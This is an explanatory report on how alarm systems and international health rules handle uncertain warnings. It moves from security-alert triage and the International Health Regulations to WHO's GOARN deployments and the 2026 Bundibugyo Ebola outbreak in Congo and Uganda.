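The United States government made the opposite mistake in 1976. Early that year an unfamiliar influenza virus infected more than 200 soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and killed one. The virus resembled the one that scientists then blamed for the 1918 pandemic. In March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole population. Vaccination began in October, and more than 40 million people had received the vaccine when officials suspended the campaign in December. The epidemic never came, but some of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, in which the immune system attacks the nerves. Later studies estimated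 about one extra case for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

The laboratories had correctly verified that the virus was new and had spread from soldier to soldier. But officials wrongly treated an outbreak at one base as a forecast for the country. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the campaign for the health department two years later, criticised officials for deciding more than they had to at that point. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it and waited to see whether the virus appeared anywhere else. Albert Sabin, who had developed the oral polio vaccine, came to recommend this during the campaign.

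BioWatch, a network of air samplers that the United States set up in 2003 to detect biological attacks, shows what happens when the base rate is close to zero. Workers collect filters from samplers in more than 30 urban areas, and laboratories test them for the DNA of a few dangerous microbes. In its first decade or so, the network produced well over a hundred positive results, none from an attack. Many came from bacteria that live naturally in the environment, including close relatives of the bacterium that causes tularaemia, a serious infection.

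These results were benign triggers, and federal officials objected to calling them false because the DNA really was in the air. The distinction made little difference to a city's health department, which still had to decide whether to evacuate people or hand out antibiotics. Local officials learned to wait for other evidence. No one could be sure that the network would detect a real attack, either. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department running it lacked reliable information on what the network could do.

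Checking the alarm at Target would have taken someone a few hours, while the response in 1976 carried a medical risk. An alarm's precision may therefore be high enough to justify an immediate check but not a mass campaign.

### Remedies and what they cost

*Staged confirmation* puts tests that take little effort first and more demanding ones later, as WHO does when it reduces hundreds of thousands of raw signals a week to a handful of events. It saves more work than any other remedy, but it takes time, and each stage misses some real threats. If three stages each pass 95% of real threats, only 86% get through all three. Staff can also confirm an alarm by waiting for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses this waiting as a middle course between acting on every signal and ignoring them all. Waiting does little harm while an intruder is still exploring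 a network, but it is dangerous when cases of a virus are doubling every few days.

The response can have stages too. A health agency can warn doctors and order tests on a weak signal, prepare vaccine on a stronger one and start vaccinating only when the disease spreads. Each stage needs a condition for moving to the next and another for stopping. The 1976 campaign had no agreed point at which officials would reconsider.

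*Ranking by severity* sends analysts the most serious alarms first, much as security teams rank software flaws. But the early signs of a serious event can look trivial, and few ranking systems would have put the first sign of the xz backdoor near the top. Attackers who know how alarms are ranked can also keep their activity below the level that attracts attention.

Under a *fixed alarm budget*, managers decide how many false alarms analysts can handle each day, say ten, and then choose the detector that catches the most attacks within that limit. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) compared detectors this way in a simulated company modelled on Google's published descriptions of its systems. Simple pattern-matching rules found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 a day, they found 1%. A method that combined weak signals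 about the same person or machine found 49% with at most ten false alarms a day.

The budget has to grow with the organisation. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger without raising the budget, the share of attacks found fell by half. A fixed limit is also dangerous in a real emergency, when the number of true alarms rises, so managers need a way to bring in extra staff.

With *feedback on outcomes*, analysts find out what became of the alarms they closed or passed on. Without it, they cannot learn which of their habits work. Managers can also use it to see which rules produce only noise. For example, one person interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues went through old tickets with clients to find alarms the clients did not want. Feedback takes up experienced investigators' time. At the supercomputing centre, an investigation after a successful attack took 53 days on average.

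*Rotating staff* between alarm duty and other work gives them a rest from repetitive decisions, but none of the experiments described here tested it. Rotation would probably reduce local knowledge, since a newcomer does not know about the nightly backups or the drop tables. The analysts interviewed by Alahmadi and colleagues considered such knowledge vital for recognising a benign trigger.

*Planted test alarms* show whether people are still paying attention. Airport security services add pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags. Managers can then measure sensitivity, which is otherwise hard when real threats are rare. Test alarms may also keep analysts in practice. Layman and colleagues describe an experiment in which people trained on alarms that were real 52% of the time later caught more threats, and raised fewer false alarms, than those trained on alarms that were real 12%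 of the time. But test alarms take time away from real ones, and staff may learn to recognise them. Someone must also be able to identify a test alarm before it sets off a real response.

A filter's mistakes are also hard to notice. A false alarm that reaches an analyst annoys them and leaves a record, but when software closes a real alarm, usually nobody finds out until the damage appears. In Canale's simulation, an AI model used as a filter removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but it also removed 31% to 44% of the attacks, which Canale could count only because he had planted them.

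Canale then used fixed rules to limit which alarms the model could close, and sent the most serious ones straight to analysts. The complete system, with Google's Gemini 4 as the model, found 61% of the attacks and raised 5.8 false alarms a day. The model closed none of the 25 detected attacks that the rules left to it, but it closed four detected attacks in three new simulations. The system found only 17% of attacks of the types that Canale had kept out of the tuning, so most of those attacks would never have reached an analyst.

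Some attacks set off no alarm, so alerts alone cannot show how many were missed. Yang and colleagues compared the supercomputing centre's alerts with its reports on 11 successful attacks and found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of them.

Organisations can estimate how many real alarms a filter closes by checking a random sample of the closed alarms. If a filter closes 10,000 alarms a day and ten of them are real, an analyst who examines 100 at random will find a real one about every ten days. This is a slow way to measure the filter's errors, and about 99 other real alarms go unseen in the meantime. Sampling also uses up time that the filter was meant to save, so it is easy to cut when the team is busy.

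## Getting governments to report: the International Health Regulations

A government that discovers a dangerous outbreak has a reason to keep quiet. Other countries gain most from the warning, but within days of a report they may close their borders to its people or stop buying its goods. In November 2021, scientists in Botswana and South Africa identified the Omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus. In response, other countries banned travel from all of southern Africa, which devastated the region's tourism. The Think Global Health article *Could Economic Incentives Encourage Faster Outbreak Reporting?* (October 2026) argues that concealing an outbreak becomes economically rational when openness has such results.

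Suppose reporting an outbreak would cost a country $100 million in lost trade and tourism. If the government hides the outbreak and the news gets out anyway, the country loses the same $100 million, plus another $50 million because others no longer trust it. The expected cost of hiding is then $150 million times the chance of exposure. At a 30% chance, that is $45 million, so a government that considers only money stays silent. Above about 67%, it does better to report. This calculation leaves out the people who fall ill while the outbreak spreads in secret, many of them the country's own citizens, but officials may hope the outbreak will die out by itself.

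After China was slow to report SARS, governments revised the IHR in 2005 to try to change both parts of this calculation. They made exposure more likely by letting WHO follow up unofficial reports, and tried to reduce the loss by limiting the restrictions other countries may impose.

### Deciding whether to notify

Every country must have a national IHR focal point, an office that WHO can reach at any hour. The office sends urgent messages to WHO and gathers information from hospitals, border posts and other ministries. The country must also be able to assess any report of an urgent event within 48 hours.

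Officials make this assessment with Annex 2 of the IHR. A single case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza caused by a new subtype always requires notification. Officials must answer four questions about any other event that could concern other countries, even if its cause is unknown. They must also always answer them for certain diseases listed in the chart that WHO issued with the 2005 rules, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of completing the assessment.

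The main questions are broken into 11 smaller ones, and a yes to any of these counts as a yes to the main question above it. WHO also gives examples to guide the answers. Suppose a hospital in a river town admits nine people with severe pneumonia in one week. Three die, and two of the patients are nurses. Tests for influenza, COVID-19 and other common causes find nothing. No patient has been abroad recently, but a crowded ferry takes traders across the border every day, and nobody checks their health.

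| Annex 2 question | Evidence in the invented outbreak | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the public health impact serious? | Three of nine patients have died, and health workers are ill | Yes |
| Is the event unusual or unexpected? | Nobody knows the cause | Yes |
| Is there a significant risk of international spread? | The ferry could carry infected people, though no patient is known to have travelled | Probably yes |
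| Is there a significant risk of travel or trade restrictions? | Earlier outbreaks of unexplained pneumonia led to travel bans | Yes |

The first two answers are enough to require notification. If the ministry receives the hospital's report at noon on Monday, it should finish its assessment by noon on Wednesday and notify WHO by noon on Thursday. The fourth question treats a government's main reason for staying silent as a reason to report, and enquiries from foreign officials or journalists are enough for a yes.

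Officials still have room for judgement. If tests had found ordinary seasonal influenza, officials might have answered yes only to the first question, since that virus already circulates on both sides of the river. They would not have had to notify WHO, but would have had to reassess the event as they learned more. A government that lacks the information to answer the questions should consult WHO anyway.

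### From notification to international alarm

WHO may use news stories, messages from doctors or reports from other governments without waiting for a notification, but before acting on them it must ask the government concerned to verify them. That government has 24 hours to reply and send the information it has. If it refuses WHO's offer to help assess the event and the risk is serious enough, WHO can share what it knows with other countries. Other governments should also tell WHO within 24 hours if they find travellers who brought a dangerous disease from abroad.

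WHO normally withholds a government's own notification from other countries until the disease has spread internationally, local control is likely to fail or the event has become an international emergency. This gives a government time to get help before it faces restrictions, but neighbouring countries may lose days they could have used to prepare.

The IHR define a PHEIC, the formal alarm, as an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated response. The head of WHO first consults the affected government, then takes advice from an emergency committee of outside experts, which should include at least one nominated by that government. The head of WHO makes the final decision, and the affected government cannot veto it. In July 2022 WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared mpox a PHEIC although the committee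 could not agree.

After declaring a PHEIC, the head of WHO issues temporary recommendations, such as screening travellers or tracing the contacts of patients. These are not binding and expire after three months unless WHO renews them. A country may go further if scientific evidence supports its measures and no milder measure would protect it as well. If it turns away travellers or goods, or delays them for more than 24 hours, it must give WHO its reasons within 48 hours. WHO can ask the country to reconsider but cannot overrule it.

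### Travel bans, late answers and no penalties

Governments have often ignored WHO's advice on travel. In 2014 Australia and Canada stopped issuing visas to people from the West African countries worst affected by Ebola, although WHO had advised against general travel bans. On 30 January 2020 WHO recommended no travel or trade restrictions over COVID-19. A day later the United States announced that it would bar most foreigners who had recently been in China.

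WHO's advice was not always right, since New Zealand later kept COVID-19 out for long periods by closing its borders. The case for the Omicron bans was weaker. Dutch laboratories found the variant in samples taken before South Africa reported it to WHO, so banning travel from southern Africa came too late to keep it out of Europe. Governments learn from such bans that the country with the best laboratories may suffer most.

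Governments have also missed deadlines for sharing information. China took about two days to answer WHO's first request about the Wuhan outbreak, although the limit was 24 hours. The IHR contain no sanctions, so China faced no penalty under them. If two governments disagree over the rules, they can negotiate or ask the head of WHO to mediate, but arbitration requires the consent of both.

Sanctions might not solve the problem. A fine for late reporting would encourage a government to report on the first day, but a government that was already two weeks late would have a new reason to keep hiding the outbreak. WHO also depends on the affected government to let investigators in and share samples, and a punished government might refuse.

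WHO can be slow to declare a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Its emergency committee on COVID-19 first met on 22 and 23 January 2020, when China had confirmed 557 cases and 17 deaths. The members were split, and several thought it too early to declare a PHEIC. Director-General Tedros followed their advice and waited. The committee met again on 30 January, when China had confirmed 7,711 cases. This time it supported a declaration, and Tedros made one the same day.

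WHO (2026) defends its record by noting that it had alerted countries and published detailed guidance by 11 January, when China reported the first death. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded that the outbreak probably met the criteria for a PHEIC by 22 January, but the committee hesitated and the declaration came eight days later. The panel also criticised the many governments that did little after the declaration, some of which lost the month of February.

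### Would more levels of alarm help?

Declaring a PHEIC is a yes-or-no decision, and critics say this makes declarations late. WHO has to use the same declaration to warn hospitals, attract money and tell governments that a crisis has begun, so committees wait for strong evidence. In the Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018, the committee advised against a declaration at three meetings before supporting one in July 2019. In January 2020, the COVID-19 committee complained that the yes-or-no choice was too restrictive and suggested that WHO consider an intermediate level of alert. WHO could have issued such an alert that day on weaker evidence.

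The objection to adding alert levels is that each one creates another boundary to dispute. A government that fears the economic effects of a red alert would resist an amber one too, and other countries might close their borders at amber. The slow response after 30 January also suggests that many political leaders would have ignored a weaker warning. While negotiating the latest changes to the IHR, governments rejected a proposed "early action alert" below the level of a PHEIC.

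WHO can vary its advice without adding alert levels. In August 2026, it made separate recommendations on the Bundibugyo outbreak to groups of countries based on the risk they faced (WHO, *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee*, 2026). But it can do this only after declaring a PHEIC, so it does not help in the uncertain days beforehand. An intermediate alert would probably be most useful if it released money and experts but carried no travel advice. The affected country would then have less to fear from the alert, and laboratories and hospitals could prepare without waiting for political leaders.

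### The 2024 amendments

Governments instead added a level at the top. The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted a set of amendments on 1 June 2024, and they took effect on 19 September 2025. A *pandemic emergency* is now a PHEIC caused by a communicable disease that meets four further conditions:

- It has spread widely to and within several countries, or is at high risk of doing so.
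- It exceeds the capacity of their health systems, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It causes substantial social or economic disruption, or is at high risk of doing so.
- It requires rapid and fair international action involving all parts of government and society.

The head of WHO can declare a pandemic emergency before hospitals are full, because the definition includes the words "high risk". But the event must already qualify as a PHEIC, so the new level cannot make the first alarm come earlier. Another amendment may help more with early reporting. It requires officials to apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease of unknown or new cause, a description that fits the Wuhan outbreak.

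Each country must also name a national IHR authority to coordinate its work under the rules, while the focal point handles communication with WHO. *The 2024 Amendments to the International Health Regulations* (Habibi, Eccleston-Turner and Burci, 2025) explains that many countries had left coordination to the health agency, which caused problems in acute emergencies. Border closures and emergency budgets usually involve other ministries.

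Developing countries had asked for a fairer exchange, because they were supplying information and samples with no assurance of receiving the vaccines that others made with them. The amended IHR include equity and solidarity among their principles, and the head of WHO must now work to remove barriers to vaccines, medicines and tests during a PHEIC. A new financial mechanism is meant to help countries find money for surveillance and response, but it is not the new fund that developing countries had wanted.

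Habibi and colleagues call the duty to remove barriers a possible "poisoned chalice" for WHO, which has no power over patents, prices or what rich countries buy. Governments' duties to help depend on national law and available resources. A new committee of all the parties will discuss how countries carry out the rules, but it can only advise and assist, so there is still no way to enforce the IHR.

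Amendments to the IHR bind every party that does not object in time. By November 2025 eleven governments had rejected the 2024 amendments:

- Austria, Brazil, Canada, the Czech Republic, Germany, the Netherlands and the Philippines needed to complete domestic approval first, and most promised to withdraw their rejections afterwards.
- Argentina, Israel, Italy and the United States gave no such reason.

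Switzerland accepted the amendments with a reservation about measures against misinformation, citing freedom of expression. The Holy See, which is a party to the IHR but not a member of WHO, made reservations about the financial mechanism and dispute settlement. Iran, New Zealand and Slovakia had a later start date, September 2026, because they had rejected an earlier amendment that shortened the time limits. Different versions of the rules therefore apply to different countries. If the head of WHO declares a pandemic emergency, governments that still reject the amendments will have no obligations tied to that level, but will keep those tied to a PHEIC.

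### The United States outside WHO

On 22 January 2026 the American government announced that it had completed its withdrawal from WHO. CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026) cites WHO's handling of COVID-19, its failure to reform and political influence from its member states. Whether the withdrawal is legally valid remains disputed. The drafters of WHO's constitution left out a withdrawal clause because they wanted every country to belong, according to a WHO report quoted by the news site Health Policy Watch. Bosi finds in *Can the US Leave the WHO* that the drafters accepted withdrawal only if a country could not accept a change to the constitution.

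The United States has a special claim to be able to leave WHO, because Congress reserved that right when it approved membership in 1948. Leaving required a year's notice and payment of what the country owed. The country had not paid by January 2026, and the legal site Just Security reported that the treaty's official keeper still listed it as a party. WHO (2026) said its governing bodies would consider the issues the withdrawal raised.

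The IHR are a separate set of obligations, which the United States accepted with a reservation about the powers of its states. They let a non-member that has become a party leave with six months' notice, but they do not address a member that leaves WHO, so the United States' position can be read in three ways. If its withdrawal from WHO is invalid, the IHR bind it as a member. If the withdrawal is valid, its obligations may have ended with its membership, because the IHR took effect for members through WHO's constitution. Or the United States may remain a party from outside WHO, as the Holy See is, until it withdraws from the IHR separately.

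On the first and third readings, American officials must still notify WHO under Annex 2 and answer its questions within 24 hours. The 2024 amendments do not apply to the United States on any reading, because it rejected them before leaving. WHO cannot enforce the rules, so in practice other countries depend on American officials choosing to keep sharing information.

### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

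The World Health Assembly adopted a separate treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, on 20 May 2025. It covers prevention, research, manufacturing and the supply of medical products, and relies on the IHR for alerts. The treaty is not yet in force. Countries cannot sign it until they have agreed an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing, and 60 must then ratify it.

The annex would deal with the exchange that developing countries found unfair. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and get access to the resulting vaccines, medicines and tests. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20% of their production available to WHO, at least half of it as a donation.

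Negotiators missed their first target of May 2026. They now aim to submit the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, lists points on which they had not agreed by September:

- which pathogens the annex should cover
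- which laboratories and sequence databases should take part
- how governments should set up and supervise the advisory group

After two more weeks of talks in November, Brazil's ambassador reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026).

Even a finished annex would only partly encourage countries to report early. The 20% share would become available in a pandemic emergency, when the disease would already have spread widely or be close to doing so. A country that reported an outbreak and stopped it at home would still lose trade and would receive none of those vaccines.

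### Paying countries to report

The Think Global Health article proposes that governments and development banks set up a fund or insurance scheme to pay affected countries directly. It would pay a fixed sum once the head of WHO declared a PHEIC or a pandemic emergency. Poorer countries would receive more, and rich countries would receive nothing. Because nobody would have to calculate losses, the money could arrive within days. The article compares this with compensation for farmers who report diseased animals.

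An earlier scheme shows why a simple trigger matters. In 2017 the World Bank launched the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, which included insurance to pay for outbreak response. Payment depended on conditions such as the number of deaths and spread to a second country. The insurance paid nothing for the Ebola epidemic that began in eastern Congo in 2018 and killed more than 2,000 people, because too few people died outside the country. For COVID-19, the facility allocated about $196 million in late April 2020, almost three months after the PHEIC declaration.

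But WHO declared only eight PHEICs from 2009 to 2024, or one every two years. It verified two new events in one week of August 2026, which would make about 100 a year if that week was typical. On these rough figures, only about one event in 200 would lead to a payment, so a promise of $100 million would be worth $500,000 on average to a government deciding whether to report. The chance is much higher for an outbreak that already looks severe, which is the kind a government is most tempted to hide. Still, a country that reported early and contained the disease would usually get nothing, while one that let it spread might be paid.

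If a PHEIC were the only trigger, a government that had hidden an outbreak for a month would receive the same sum as one that reported it on the first day. Governments would also have a financial interest in the declaration, which could put the head of WHO under more pressure. The fund could instead make a smaller payment whenever WHO verified an event that met the Annex 2 test. That would reward containment as well as reporting, but it would require far more payments and might attract weak or exaggerated reports. The fund would still need to check how promptly each government had reported.

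Payments can directly shorten only the delays that governments choose. Think Global Health suggests that such a fund could have paid the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda for quickly identifying and reporting the Bundibugyo outbreak. But the longest delay in that outbreak came before health workers recognised the disease, which was also a common problem in the five-country study of the 7-1-7 target. A payment to a national government would help with that only if the government spent some of it on training and laboratories, or rewarded the clinics that reported suspected outbreaks.

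## Sending responders: the Global Outbreak Alert and Response Network and its record

Few countries employ specialists in every dangerous disease, so a government that reports an outbreak may need to borrow experts. Until 2000, organisations often sent teams to the same emergency with little coordination. In April of that year WHO invited 121 people from 67 institutions to Geneva, and GOARN grew out of their meeting, according to WHO's *GOARN marks 25 years of advancing global health emergency preparedness and response* (2025).

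The network borrows nearly all its responders from its members. It now has more than 310, including public health agencies, universities, United Nations bodies and charities such as Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), which treats patients in wars and epidemics. A steering committee of 21 member institutions approves the work plan and admits new members. A small GOARN support team organises the missions from WHO's headquarters in Geneva and some of its regional offices.

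### From a request to an arrival

Suppose a health ministry is fighting a cholera outbreak and has nobody who can analyse the case reports. It asks WHO for an epidemiologist, a specialist in how diseases spread. The request then goes through these steps:

1. The support team sends every member institution a notice giving the task, the qualifications, the location and the minimum stay.
2. A contact person at each institution looks for volunteers, checks whether their employer can spare them and posts any offers on a shared website.
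3. The support team discards unsuitable offers and passes the rest to the ministry through WHO's regional or country office.
4. The ministry chooses the person it wants.
5. WHO gives that person a short consultancy contract and arranges the journey.

WHO pays for the expert's travel, basic health insurance, security and a daily allowance, but not a salary. The employer has to keep paying the expert's salary during the deployment, which usually lasts four to eight weeks, unless the expert works unpaid. The expert joins the national response, which the government commands and WHO helps to coordinate. Members can turn down any request, and GOARN cannot send anyone to a country that has not asked for help.

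By its 25th anniversary in April 2025, GOARN had sent more than 3,645 responders to over 175 emergencies in 114 countries, or about 21 people per emergency. By an earlier count, from 2023, its responders had spent a total of about 122,000 days in the field, an average of about 14 people at work each day. So GOARN is a small source of specialists, and most of the staff in a large epidemic have to come from elsewhere.

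The totals measure activity rather than results. They leave out the requests that no member could fill and the time ministries waited for someone to arrive. They also cannot show whether the experts made a difference, since some outbreaks would have ended without them, so the individual epidemics are better evidence.

### SARS, West Africa and COVID-19

| Epidemic | Alarm | Arrival of outside help | Outcome |
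|---|---|---|---|
| SARS, 2003 | WHO issues a global alert on 12 March | Teams reach Hanoi and Hong Kong in mid-March, and Guangdong in early April | 8,096 cases and 774 deaths; WHO declares the spread over on 5 July |
| Ebola in West Africa, 2014 to 2016 | Guinea's outbreak becomes public in March 2014; WHO declares a PHEIC on 8 August | First teams arrive in late March, large-scale help from September | More than 28,600 cases and 11,300 deaths |
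| COVID-19 | WHO declares a PHEIC on 30 January 2020 | An international mission visits China in February | A pandemic; the PHEIC lasts until May 2023 |

SARS was GOARN's first global test. In late February, Carlo Urbani, a WHO doctor who later died of the disease, recognised an unusual pneumonia at a private hospital in Hanoi and urged the Vietnamese government to act. The government accepted foreign experts, and Vietnam stopped the spread by the end of April after 63 cases.

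WHO needed China's permission to investigate SARS there. A team reached Beijing on 23 February, but the government did not let investigators into Guangdong, where SARS had begun, for more than five weeks. Laboratories were easier to mobilise because their scientists could work in their own countries. On 17 March WHO linked 11 laboratories in nine countries, and within a month they had established that a new coronavirus caused the disease.

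GOARN deserves only part of the credit for ending SARS. Most patients became highly infectious only after they were visibly ill, so hospitals could stop the virus by isolating them, and local staff did nearly all of that work.

Harvey Fineberg chaired an independent committee that reviewed how the IHR had worked during the 2009 influenza pandemic. Its 2011 report found WHO better suited to short, local emergencies than to long, global ones. The committee recommended a much larger reserve of public health workers, which would have expanded GOARN. Governments still had not created that reserve when Ebola appeared in Guinea three years later.

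Ebola had been spreading in Guinea since about December 2013 when a laboratory in France identified it in March 2014. MSF already had staff in the area treating malaria, and WHO and GOARN partners sent teams and a mobile laboratory within about ten days. But reported cases fell in the spring, and some responders left while the virus continued to spread undetected. By the time WHO declared a PHEIC in August, Liberia and Sierra Leone had large epidemics as well.

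Containing the Ebola outbreaks in West Africa took far more people than GOARN could supply. The CDC, the American public health agency, sent more than 1,400 staff in the first year and the American military sent about 3,000, according to *Ebola Containment in Central and West Africa* (del Olmo Suárez-Llanos, García-Vaz and Diago Navarro, 2026). MSF had about 60 workers there in the first two weeks and more than 1,000 by the end of the year. In 2015, an independent panel led by Barbara Stocking, a former head of Oxfam in Britain, concluded that WHO had neither the capacity nor the culture to run a full emergency response. WHO's member states set up a permanent emergencies programme the following year.

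COVID-19 exposed a different weakness, because every country needed its own experts at the same time. GOARN sent 249 people to 46 countries between January 2020 and early May 2023. In the Western Pacific, the WHO region that stretches from China to the Pacific islands, it completed 24 deployments in the first quarter of 2020 but only two in the second, after governments closed their borders. Visas, quarantine and cancelled flights delayed the experts who were willing to go.

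Many senior people could not leave their jobs at home, and many of those who volunteered instead did not meet the requirements. One answer was to have a more experienced colleague advise responders remotely, as happened when a team of two travelled to Micronesia and the Marshall Islands. Remote advice probably works better for analysing data than for showing nurses how to protect themselves in a crowded ward.

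### How the Bundibugyo virus spread unseen

Nobody knows exactly when the 2026 Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of the Congo began. The earliest documented patient fell ill on 24 April, according to Akem and Oben (2026), in *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*. That patient was a health worker in Bunia, the capital of Ituri province, and had probably caught the virus from someone else. Other evidence points to an earlier start:

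- CDC estimated that the first person fell ill around 1 April.
- The Red Cross said that three of its workers, who later died, had probably been exposed in late March.
- The genome comparison that WHO cited suggests early to mid-March.
- Some models cited by del Olmo Suárez-Llanos and colleagues allow for a start in February.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A genome comparison dates the most recent common ancestor of the sampled viruses, so it can miss earlier infections that left no trace in the samples. As in Wuhan, the choice of date also affects how surveillance is judged. If the count starts on 24 April, a first laboratory test on 30 April would arguably have met the seven-day detection limit of the 7-1-7 target, although the virus had been spreading for weeks by then.

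Several failures allowed the virus to spread. Congo's health minister said that mourners at the health worker's funeral touched the body, which is highly infectious after a death from Ebola, because they believed a mystical illness was responsible. In Mongbwalu, the gold-mining area where WHO's first signal came from, a former mayor estimated that 60 to 80 people died, as many as eight in a day, before local officials alerted the health authorities. Reuters reported both accounts in a story carried by MyJoyOnline.

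The samples tested on 30 April went into a GeneXpert, an automated machine that looks for specific pieces of a virus's genetic material. Jean-Jacques Muyembe, who heads the national laboratory in Kinshasa, gave that date in an interview published by Michigan Public (2026). The machine's Ebola test, the one most widely used in earlier outbreaks, detects only the Zaire species, as MSF Access' *The diagnostic blind spot in the 2026 Bundibugyo Ebola disease outbreak* (2026) explains. Zaire had caused 15 of Congo's 16 previous outbreaks, so it was reasonable to test for it first, but it was a mistake not to go on to test for other species.

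The Bunia laboratory set the negative samples aside. It lacked the equipment to identify other species, which only two laboratories in the country had. One was in Kinshasa, more than 1,000 kilometres away, and the other in Goma, which the M23 rebel group controls. "Our surveillance system didn't work," Muyembe said, as quoted in Michigan Public's *WHO chief concerned over 'scale and speed' of Ebola outbreak* (2026).

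When local officials did send samples to Kinshasa, the samples arrived at 17°C instead of the required 4°C and were so small that the laboratory could run only a few tests. On 14 May the laboratory still found an Ebola virus other than Zaire in eight of 13 samples, and sequencing showed that it was Bundibugyo.

An alert doctor might have suspected Ebola without the test. Mukesh Kapila argues in *DRC's Ebola Lessons* (2026), a column for Health Policy Watch, that the cluster of health workers' deaths in Mongbwalu should have raised the alarm at once. Malaria, typhoid and yellow fever are common in Ituri and look much like early Ebola, but they mainly kill patients rather than the people caring for them. Internal WHO documents seen by Reuters also blamed low suspicion among health workers.

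Suppose the Bunia laboratory had sent its samples to Kinshasa on 30 April and had an answer on 4 May, ten days earlier than it did. If the number of infections was doubling every ten days, responders would have started with about half as many people infected. *Estimation of the size of the Ebola outbreak caused by Bundibugyo virus* (McCabe, Ebbarnezh and colleagues, 2026) uses that doubling time as its main assumption to work out roughly how large the epidemic was by 27 May.

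One of two estimates of the Ebola epidemic's size was based on deaths. Congo had reported 240 confirmed or suspected deaths, and in the main scenario Ebola had caused 30% of these, or 72. About 33% of patients died in earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, so 72 deaths imply about 218 patients. But patients who died did so an average of about 11 days after falling ill, and the epidemic had roughly doubled in that time, which raised the estimate to 451 cases.

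The other method estimated cases from the number of infected travellers. Only a small share of Ituri's people cross into Uganda on any day, so three infected arrivals suggested about 945 cases in Ituri. This figure may be too high, because at least two of the three had travelled to seek treatment, which made them more likely to cross than other people. Across all their assumptions, McCabe and colleagues put the total between about 280 and 2,520. Laboratories had confirmed 381 cases by 3 June.

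### The response in Congo

Tedros declared a PHEIC a day after Congo announced the outbreak, becoming the first head of WHO to do so before convening an emergency committee. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the reasons. Eight of 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that many more cases were undetected. Two infected people with no apparent link to each other had also turned up within 24 hours in Kampala, Uganda's capital, which would be unlikely if only a handful of people were infected.

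The hesitation that had delayed the COVID-19 declaration did not recur. Within 72 hours of Congo's announcement, WHO had also delivered 11.5 tonnes of supplies, according to the WHO Regional Office for Africa's *WHO ramps up support* (2026). More than 35 experts and first responders from WHO and the Congolese health ministry had gone to Ituri.

But the epidemic was already large. Congo had 246 suspected cases when the outbreak became public, about five times as many as Guinea had in March 2014, according to Think Global Health's comparison of six Ebola outbreaks (2026). Testing could not keep up. A WHO official quoted in Polity's *Test shortages slow fight against Ebola in Congo, WHO official says* (2026) said laboratories could run only six Bundibugyo tests an hour, which is at most 144 a day.

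The count of confirmed cases in Congo then grew as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed cases | New cases a day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May | 8 | – |
| 3 June | 381 | 21 |
| 29 June | 1,333 | 37 |
| 26 August | 5,794 | 77 |
| 17 November | 11,613 | 70 |
| 2 December | 12,550 | 62 |

The early rise partly reflects better testing. The epidemic has not accelerated since the summer, but it has shrunk only a little. Deaths among confirmed patients rose from 5,678 on 17 November to 6,209 on 2 December. On that later date, WHO counted active spread in 44 health zones, the districts that organise local care.

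Because this species has no licensed vaccine or treatment, responders depend mainly on *contact tracing*. They list everyone a patient may have infected and check on each person daily for 21 days, the longest the virus takes to cause symptoms. Anyone who falls ill can then go into isolation before infecting many others. On 26 August tracers saw 22,091 of the 26,850 people on their lists, or 82.3%. Over the eight weeks to early December the weekly share seen stayed between 79% and 84%, below the target of 95%, and was lowest in North Kivu province.

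These rates cover only listed contacts. If tracers list half of a patient's contacts and see 80% of those, they reach 40% of the people at risk. Many patients never enter the system. WHO found that 452 of the 720 deaths reported in the three weeks to 17 November had occurred outside treatment centres, many of them among young children. Relatives probably cared for those patients without protection.

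Insecurity remains the biggest obstacle, and Ituri alone has about a million displaced people. Some patients have fled from care, and residents have attacked burial teams. Xinhua's *WHO updates Ebola response recommendations, urging better security and faster research* (2026) reports that WHO's emergency committee met again in November and also drew attention to infections from unsafe injections in clinics.

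On 27 August Congo began giving health workers Ervebo, a vaccine against the Zaire species, although nobody knows whether it protects people against Bundibugyo. A trial of possible treatments had enrolled more than 250 patients by the end of the month.

### Why Uganda stopped the virus

Uganda confirmed its first case on 15 May and its second on 16 May, when it also activated its national task force. By August it had recorded 20 cases and two deaths. It had found no new case since 16 July, and the emergency committee praised its rapid control of the virus, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee on the epidemic of Ebola* (2026). The government announced on 28 July that local spread had stopped, according to ESCMID's *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026). Uganda completed 42 days of extra monitoring, twice the longest incubation period, on 27 August.

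In the first days, Uganda was already listing far more contacts per patient than Congo. By 18 May Uganda had listed 127 contacts of two confirmed patients, while Congo had listed 541 contacts for 516 suspected patients, or about one each. Uganda also had emergency centres in several regions and teams that had used the same tracing software in other outbreaks, including one caused by another Ebola species.

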